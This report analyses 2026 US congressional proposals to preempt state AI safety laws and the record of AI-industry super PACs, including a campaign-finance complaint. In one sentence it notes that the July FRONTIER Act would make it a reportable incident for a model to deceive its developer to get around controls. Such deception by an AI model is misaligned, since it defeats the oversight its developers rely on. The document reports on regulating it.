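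Lawyers disagreed about how many other laws the ban would reach. Some commentators thought it would affect only the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock expected courts to go further, because they usually look at what a state law does as well as how it is worded. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a Supreme Court case about a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The court held that a federal law barring states from regulating slaughterhouse operations overrode the sales ban, because the ban in practice regulated how slaughterhouses operated.

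The same reasoning could apply to chatbots. A state law that forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm regulates a product already on the market. But if a company can comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat the law as a rule about development. Bullock thought Idaho's law on conversational AI might be preempted for this reason.

### The test in New York and Texas

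Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the RAISE Act and its counterparts in California and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. New York would lose its own rules, but its attorney general could enforce the federal ones.

Some of the federal rules are weaker than New York's. Developers would have 15 days to report most incidents, instead of 72 hours, and would no longer have to keep the state informed about who owns them. The federal rule on stolen models is stronger, because developers would have to report a theft even if nobody had been hurt. New York might argue that it can keep its deadline for incidents involving released models, since the draft leaves activities after release to the states. The wording partly supports that argument,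 although the sponsors clearly meant to replace the state's rule.

Texas's AI law, known as TRAIGA, forbids, among other things, developing an AI system intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly preempt that ban. But the law also forbids distributing such a system, and the draft leaves distribution to the states.

| State rule | Under the June draft | Federal replacement |
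|---|---|---|
| New York: publish a safety plan | Suspended | A similar plan, with outside audits |
| New York: report most incidents within 72 hours | Suspended, though the state might contest this for released models | A report within 15 days |
| New York: file ownership information | Probably suspended | None |
| Texas: no developing AI systems to produce abuse material | Suspended | None |
| Texas: no distributing such systems | Survives | Not needed |
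| Both: general criminal, privacy and product liability laws | Survive | Not needed |

The draft would mostly replace New York's safety rules with its own, but in Texas it would suspend a ban on building software for child abuse without replacing it. The practical loss might be small, because Texas could still act once someone released the system. But the sponsors would have had to explain why a law about catastrophic risks should suspend that ban.

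### Who objected and why

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Their AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock, who also opposed the draft as written, replied that no other bill in Congress did either. He noted that both sponsors were fairly junior and that neither seemed to have party leaders' support.

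Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. He called preemption "a generational mistake" and said the draft would turn a floor of state laws "into a federal ceiling". His nonprofit was already running ads in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

Carson had told CNBC that he could accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law. The draft's safety rules dealt mainly with catastrophes, but its preemption clause could override state laws on other subjects. In *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, MacKenzie described the nonprofit's fear that states would lose protections for artists, civil rights and children online. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss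 of control over AI but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

Labor groups also objected, although the draft would require employers to tell workers when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff. Employers would have to include this in their 60-day notice and estimate the share of lost jobs that AI accounted for, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. The requirement would not protect workers' jobs. Bullock counted Colorado's rules on automated decisions among the laws most likely to be preempted. State lawmakers, including Doug Fiefia of Utah, also opposed the three-year freeze.

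The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry groups also opposed the bill. The White House wanted preemption but was wary of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A bill that satisfied Democrats on safety could therefore lose the president's support.

The draft met much of Leading the Future's request for consistent national rules, but the technology companies linked to the network wanted different things from such a law. The draft would give Andreessen Horowitz the division of power it had proposed, but it would also mandate audits, which the firm's policy staff opposed. The startups the firm invests in would mostly avoid those audits and still benefit from the preemption. The draft also included, in some form, most of the duties on developers that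 OpenAI later proposed in July.

Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, had endorsed the White House recommendations, and the draft took the same approach to state power as those recommendations. But the draft imposed duties on developers that went well beyond the "minimally burdensome" standard the White House had asked for. It was easier for the network to support a national framework in general than to choose which duties its donors should accept.

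### The narrower bill of July

On July 23 the same six lawmakers introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the draft's rules for the most advanced models but dropped its sections on education and the workforce. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said advice from researchers and civil society groups had improved the bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. The table compares the draft with the new bill, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

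| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Any that specifically regulate the development of an AI model | Rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| State laws protecting children | Some at risk | Preserved |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No expiry date listed |
| Yearly or more frequent audits | Every six months above $500 million in revenue | Yearly above $50 million in revenue and from $1 billion in AI spending |
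| Continuous outside assessment | Not separate from the audits | Above $5 billion in revenue and from $10 billion in AI spending |
| Federal power to stop a model | None | Temporary emergency orders |

The preemption clause had shrunk to roughly the subjects the federal law would cover. Trahan's office said the clause targeted the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. California's training-data law and the Texas ban would probably survive. Bullock had recommended that states give up only the rules that Congress replaces, and predicted that most safety groups would then support the bill or stay neutral. The first response, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), was more cautious, welcoming the revision without endorsing it.

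The new spending thresholds narrowed the gap that New York's revenue test had left for well-funded developers with few sales. Under the July bill, such a company would face an audit with as little as $50 million in revenue. The bill also made it a reportable incident for a model to deceive its developer to get around controls in a way that shows the model has become more dangerous.

The emergency orders were the largest addition. An auditor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days and then, after a formal finding, for 90 days at a time. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

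The July bill would also give developers some protection from the government by making its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. On June 12 the Trump administration had used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock criticized that decision as improvised and lacking due process.

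The revision was a mixed result for Leading the Future. The largest developers would still get one set of safety rules, possibly permanently. But the sponsors now targeted only three of the many AI laws that states had passed, so most of the patchwork of state laws that the network had complained about would remain. A company would still have to follow different state rules on deepfakes, chatbots and automated decisions.

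### Child safety and the rival bills

Majority Leader Steve Scalise still insisted that any AI law override state laws. Democrats wanted something in return, and child safety was an obvious candidate because members of both parties supported it. Yet the June draft contained no child protections. According to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, a spokesperson for Obernolte said Obernolte wanted Congress to pass them in a separate bill, one of several that would carry out the White House recommendations.

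Putting preemption and child safety in separate bills made each bill simpler but made it harder to trade one for the other, because Democrats who voted for preemption first would have no guarantee that the child-safety bill would follow. Bullock thought it made no political sense to threaten state child-safety laws, which have powerful supporters, in a bill that gave those supporters nothing. The July bill left such laws alone, which removed that objection but also left child-safety groups with little reason to campaign for the bill.

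Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried to cover several subjects in one bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which combined a national framework with strict safeguards for children. Other members wanted to act on one problem at a time, and the Future of Privacy Forum listed five federal bills on chatbots alone. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had a bill to protect AI company employees who warn of serious dangers. The June draft would protect employees only if they reported a violation of federal law, so it would not cover someone who warned about a dangerous but legal experiment.

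Members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The House did not vote on it before the election.

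### After the Democratic victory

Democrats won both chambers in November but would not take control until January. The old Congress returned for a lame-duck session, so called because many of its members were about to leave. Bills that a Congress does not pass die when its term ends in early January, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

In November, one of the House bill's sponsors proposed making its standards a minimum instead of a maximum, which would let states keep stronger laws. For Leading the Future, that could be worse than no federal law, because companies would face new federal duties in addition to most of the state rules.

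With each new proposal, supporters of a federal law gave up more of the preemption that the network wanted most. In 2025, Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing nearly all their AI laws for ten years. The June 2026 draft would have overridden only state laws on AI development, the July bill only laws on three subjects, and the November plan only rules weaker than the federal ones.

The last option for passing preemption in 2026 was to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress passes that bill almost every year, usually in December, and members often try to add proposals that could not pass alone. Scalise tried this with preemption in 2025 and then conceded that the defense bill was not the "best place" for it, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. His position was weaker a year later. The bill normally needs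 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could block an addition they disliked. They also had little reason to accept terms in December that they could renegotiate in January, when they would be in the majority. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws.

A federal law remained possible in 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thought the new Congress might produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump could veto whatever it passed, and his administration wanted light rules and broad preemption. Democrats would therefore have to offer him some limit on state power or find two-thirds majorities to override him. Ted Lieu had objected to "preempting with nothing", which left room for a bargain like the one Obernolte and Trahan had attempted.

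Delay favors the states because their laws stay in force while Congress negotiates. New York's RAISE Act takes effect just before the new Congress meets.

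## How far the money changed results

Leading the Future ended 2026 without the federal law it wanted, so the case for its success depends on the elections. Of the 28 candidates it had supported by early July, 27 went on to win their primaries. Alex Bores, the only person it spent heavily to defeat, lost. This record doesn't show whether any of those results would have been different without its money.

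### What a high win rate measures

Suppose a super PAC spends $20 million on 30 races. It puts $200,000 into each of 25 safe seats, $5 million in all, and its candidates win every one. It puts the other $15 million into five competitive races. Its candidates win the two races where it spent $1 million each and lose the three where it spent $2 million, $4 million and $7 million.

| Way of scoring | Result |
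|---|---|
| Races won | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Competitive races won | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Money behind winners, all races | $7 million of $20 million (35%) |
| Money behind winners, competitive races | $2 million of $15 million (13%) |

Of the 30 candidates the super PAC backed, 27 (90 percent) won. If the five competitive races were coin tosses, 27 or 28 of the 30 would be expected to win without the super PAC's money, so its $20 million produced no visible improvement in the win rate.

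Fairshake, the crypto network whose methods Leading the Future copied, had a similar record in 2026. Its spokesperson told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White, who tracks the technology industry's political money, sorted the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, one more than expected from coin tosses. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side.

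White calls this a "back the winners" strategy. In her view, small sums in safe races reward loyal lawmakers and raise the network's win rate. After the 2024 elections, Fairshake cited a 91 percent win rate as proof of what voters wanted.

Scoring by dollars also has a weakness, because super PACs tend to spend most where their candidate is in trouble. If that candidate loses, the money was not enough to win the race, but it may still have narrowed the defeat.

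### The two AI networks scored separately

The most widely available post-election figures combine crypto and AI money. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races whose results were known the morning after the election. The side these industries backed lost nine of them. Their super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

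Most of that was crypto money. By White's later count, the crypto industry spent $64 million in Ohio alone to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. That is more than the $58.6 million she reports Fairshake spent on the three general election races it lost, including Ohio, so the Ohio figure probably covers other groups or earlier spending. The combined total is therefore weak evidence about Leading the Future, which mostly avoided close races in November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of *The Intercept*'s analysis, 31 percent of the network's general election spending by October 26 had gone to competitive races, all of it for Darline Graham in South Carolina.

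The table shows the two AI networks separately. The early-summer totals come from OpenSecrets, as reported by WYSU (2026). The last row covers the close November races discussed earlier and includes the networks' spending on the same candidates in their primaries.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional races, to early summer | $23.5 million | $16.6 million |
| General election, to October 26 | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |
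| Manhattan primary | $8.1 million against Bores, who lost | At least $13 million for Bores |
| Money behind winners in close November races | About $0.3 million of $6 million | About $0.3 million of $1.1 million |

By the last measure, about 5 percent of Leading the Future's money in close races went to winners, compared with about 24 percent of Public First's. Adding the Manhattan primary reverses the order, raising Leading the Future's share to nearly 60 percent and lowering Public First's to about 2 percent. Since one race can reverse the order, neither network has fought enough close races for its share to mean much. Counting Bores's defeat as a success also assumes that the ads caused it, which nobody has established.

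### What research says about political advertising

Political scientists have tried to measure how much campaigning changes election results, which a list of winners cannot show, and have mostly found small effects. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and left a comparable group alone. Most tested mail, phone calls and home visits. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Campaigns had more success in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply choose by party.

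*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race on samples totaling 34,000 people. Seeing one ad changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed vote intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The effects were just as small during the primaries, which seems to contradict Kalla and Broockman. But the 2016 candidates were already famous, unlike most people running for an open House seat.

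*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compared results across the country from 2000 to 2018 and found that television ads affected races for lower offices much more than presidential races.

These findings suggest that Leading the Future's money had its best chance of changing results in primaries for open seats, where it introduced newcomers such as Chris Gober in Texas. It had less chance in South Carolina, where voters could rely on party labels and both sides advertised heavily. Manhattan is harder to judge because, although the race was a primary and Bores was not well known when the ads began, his allies bought more advertising than his opponents did. An effect of 0.7 points would not have closed his four-point gap. Repeated ads might have a larger effect, but the experiments did not test months of ads against an even larger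 opposing campaign.

The crypto industry's results in 2026 fit this pattern. In competitive primaries and runoffs, nearly two thirds of its money backed winners, according to White. In competitive general election races, including those where it supported an underdog, the share was about one sixth. Advertising explains only part of the difference, because the industry's largest spending in the November races backed Republicans in a year when Democrats did well.

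### How each side judged the cycle

Leading the Future has said its purpose is to build a group of allies in Congress. The network did well by that standard, which counts a win in a safe seat as a success whether or not the ads made any difference. The standard is reasonable for a lobbying group, but meeting it does not show that the network changed who was elected. When Bores lost, Josh Vlasto spoke only of continuing to support candidates who favored a national framework.

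Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," Stan reported. Shortly before the election, its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, had said that the rival network was "going dark" and that "Its biggest backers are walking away." He was partly right, as known filings list no gift to the network from the Brockmans or Andreessen Horowitz after February 2026. But the network still had about $20 million after the election, and Public First had lost the race on which it spent by far the most.

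WIRED headlined its assessment "The biggest pro-AI super PAC network didn't really impact the midterms". It contrasted the roughly $100 million the network had at launch with the $20 million it had left, according to Stan. The network's known federal independent expenditures came to $37.6 million, not the $80 million those figures might suggest, and only about half of the $100 million had arrived by the end of 2025. The headline is fair for the general election, where the network's largest bet failed and most of its other money went to safe seats. It is less certain for the primaries, where a few hundred thousand dollars could have mattered in an open race. Chow concluded similarly, but more cautiously, that pro-AI super PACs "struggled to turn spending into victories".

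Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already told Politico in early October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The conservative site Townhall made the claim stronger in its headline, *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026). Altman spoke a month before the vote, so he was judging the primaries and the public mood. He also had a reason to distance OpenAI from the network, because many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donations. His remark is still notable because he heads the company most often associated with the network.

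### Bills that lawmakers softened or dropped

The network's influence would not show up in election results if legislators weakened their bills to avoid becoming its next target. White thought such pressure was one of the network's main purposes. Before the New York primary, she said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to affect AI regulation much, and that the super PACs were "sending a message to other candidates". She called the spending "a real experiment" in whether such money could sway races.

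The RAISE Act is the most plausible case of the money softening a bill. Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote it in the weeks after the network named Bores as a target. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Hochul was considering a weaker version, and quotes Brendan Fischer of Campaign Legal Center, who alleged that "a small group of megadonors" was using its money to pressure officeholders in both parties. But technology lobbyists had also sought changes, and Hochul had her own objections to the bill. No public evidence connects her decision to the super PAC's threat.

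The network is even less likely to explain why the bills in Utah and Florida failed. The decisive opponents were the White House and Florida's House speaker, and both had taken their positions before the network endorsed any state legislators. Legislators in both states also had more to fear from the president and their own leaders than from a super PAC.

Matt Sledge wrote in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that general election candidates were competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety and regulation. In Congress, each new version of the main House proposal overrode fewer state laws than the one before, which is hard to reconcile with widespread fear of the super PAC network.

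The results in Illinois were another reason for legislators not to be afraid. La Shawn Ford, a state representative who had supported bills to regulate AI and crypto, ran for Congress in the 7th District, according to Fortune (2026). Crypto super PACs spent $2.5 million against him, but he won the primary and the general election. Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor, won a Senate seat after Fairshake spent more than $10 million to stop her. White cautioned after the primaries that the two might just have been strong candidates. Still, she argued that crypto's influence in Congress depended on lawmakers' fear of its electoral power, and that its losses in 2026 had greatly reduced that power.

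The network may have deterred some legislators who never talked about it. The only public evidence of this is a suggestive sequence of events in New York and the opinions of the network's opponents.

### Access to the winners

Spending on candidates who would win anyway makes more sense if the aim is to get their attention afterward. "The goal may just be to buy themselves a few friends in Congress," Sledge told The Intercept. He added that members who can stop a bill may be as useful as members who can pass one. Blocking bills helps an industry worried about strict regulation, but it only partly serves Leading the Future, because the network needs Congress to pass a law that overrides the states.

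There is good evidence that donors get more access to politicians, though that evidence is about direct donations. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All of those members had given to political campaigns, but the group told only a randomly chosen set of offices. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors.

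Super PAC money could have a weaker effect than an ordinary donation because it never reaches the candidate, or a stronger one because the sums are hundreds of times larger. Campaign Legal Center argues that AI donors have already bought influence over policy, first through their gifts to President Trump's inauguration and then through the midterms. No such influence is visible yet among the candidates Leading the Future supported. Most of the newcomers among them do not take office until January 2027 and have cast no votes on AI.

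The change of control in Congress has probably made some of this access less valuable. About half of the network's independent expenditures supported Republicans, who will be in the minority, and new minority members have little say over which bills reach a vote. The network spent less on sitting Democrats such as Ritchie Torres and Yvette Clarke, but they will be in the majority that decides what any national AI law contains.

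### A public turned against the donors

The money could also have hurt the network's cause by giving opponents something to campaign against. *Fortune* reported that AI and crypto spending became a "lightning rod" in the Illinois primaries, and Annie Andrews campaigned against it in South Carolina. According to Bot Mutiny, Bores told *The Intercept* that the campaign against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

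The most direct evidence on voters is a Data for Progress poll of over 3,000 likely voters in Ohio, Michigan and Iowa. About three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped that candidate, Bot Mutiny reported. The poll probably exaggerates the effect, since it was commissioned by Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future, and people nearly always dislike special-interest money when asked about it in the abstract. Few voters knew who was paying for an ad from a group called American Mission, and many partisans would support their party's candidate even if they knew.

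The networks' spending may be better evidence. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by late October, Sledge reported in The Intercept. He and the observers he interviewed think the public backlash explains the decline. Some decline was likely anyway, because the networks had always favored primaries, where money has more effect. But if the industry had expected its help to be welcome, it would have had little reason to leave $20 million unspent with control of both chambers at stake, unless it was saving the money for 2028.

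Opposition to AI predates the super PACs, and people would object to data centers over water use and electricity bills even if Leading the Future had never existed. The network's spending probably gave that anger a political target. In July, before data centers came to dominate the campaign, Axios judged that candidates were "not definitively winning or losing on the AI issue alone".

### The Delaware companies and the complaint

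Judging the money's effect requires knowing what it paid for, and the public record does not show that for most of the network's spending. The nonprofit Build American AI discloses neither its donors nor most of its spending. The two super PACs that bought the ads disclose their donors but report almost all their payments under the names of two little-known companies.

By late October, American Mission had reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big had reported paying $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. The $38.7 million total is slightly more than all of the network's known federal independent expenditures because the payments also covered other services.

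On May 5, 2026, Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed an FEC complaint against the two super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. At the time, Think Big had paid 96.8 percent of its money to a company called Lantern, and American Mission had paid 94.4 percent of its money to another called Summit Ridge. Campaign Legal Center found that both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and gave mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website. The only other known client of either company was American Mission Florida, which belongs to the same network as the super PACs. Yet the super PACs reported buying services from them including polling, research, television ads, text messages, direct mail and consulting.

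Federal law requires a political committee to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, along with the amount and purpose. A committee that hires an advertising firm does not normally have to list everyone the firm then pays. The FEC set out this exception in a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign because the firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract independently and expected to have other clients.

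The complaint argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern fail these tests and merely pass the money along. The FEC has acted against campaigns that used a vendor this way, including Woody Jenkins's 1996 Senate campaign in Louisiana. That campaign paid a phone-bank company through its media firm because Jenkins did not want the public to know he was using a company tied to the white supremacist David Duke.

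The facts in the complaint support its claim that the companies are not ordinary vendors. The evidence about who controls them is weaker, because the public record does not show whether either company has its own officers or employees. In the Jenkins case the candidate admitted the purpose of the arrangement, but nobody has admitted it here. The law is also unsettled. In 2022, three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about a pro-Trump committee, partly because they thought a committee had to name the final recipient only if the company in between was "merely a conduit". Campaign Legal Center challenged that dismissal in court.

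The super PACs denied wrongdoing and said they complied with campaign finance law, according to *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026). Leading the Future also told WIRED that its methods were legal, but it has not publicly explained why it needed the two companies.

Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests a fairly ordinary reason, which is that consultants may not want the public to know they work for opponents of AI regulation. Political firms usually serve only one party, and some may fear losing clients if they openly join an effort that helps both. The practice is not unique to the AI industry. Campaign Legal Center filed similar complaints against Lead Left, a super PAC active in Democratic primaries, and against Brandon Herrera, a congressional candidate in Texas.

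Without the final recipients' names, outsiders cannot tell how much of the $38.7 million paid for airtime and how much went to consultants. They also cannot check whether the super PACs hired firms that were working for the candidates the PACs supported, which would affect whether the spending was independent. The FEC could demand the companies' records, but in late October it had too few commissioners to act on the complaint.
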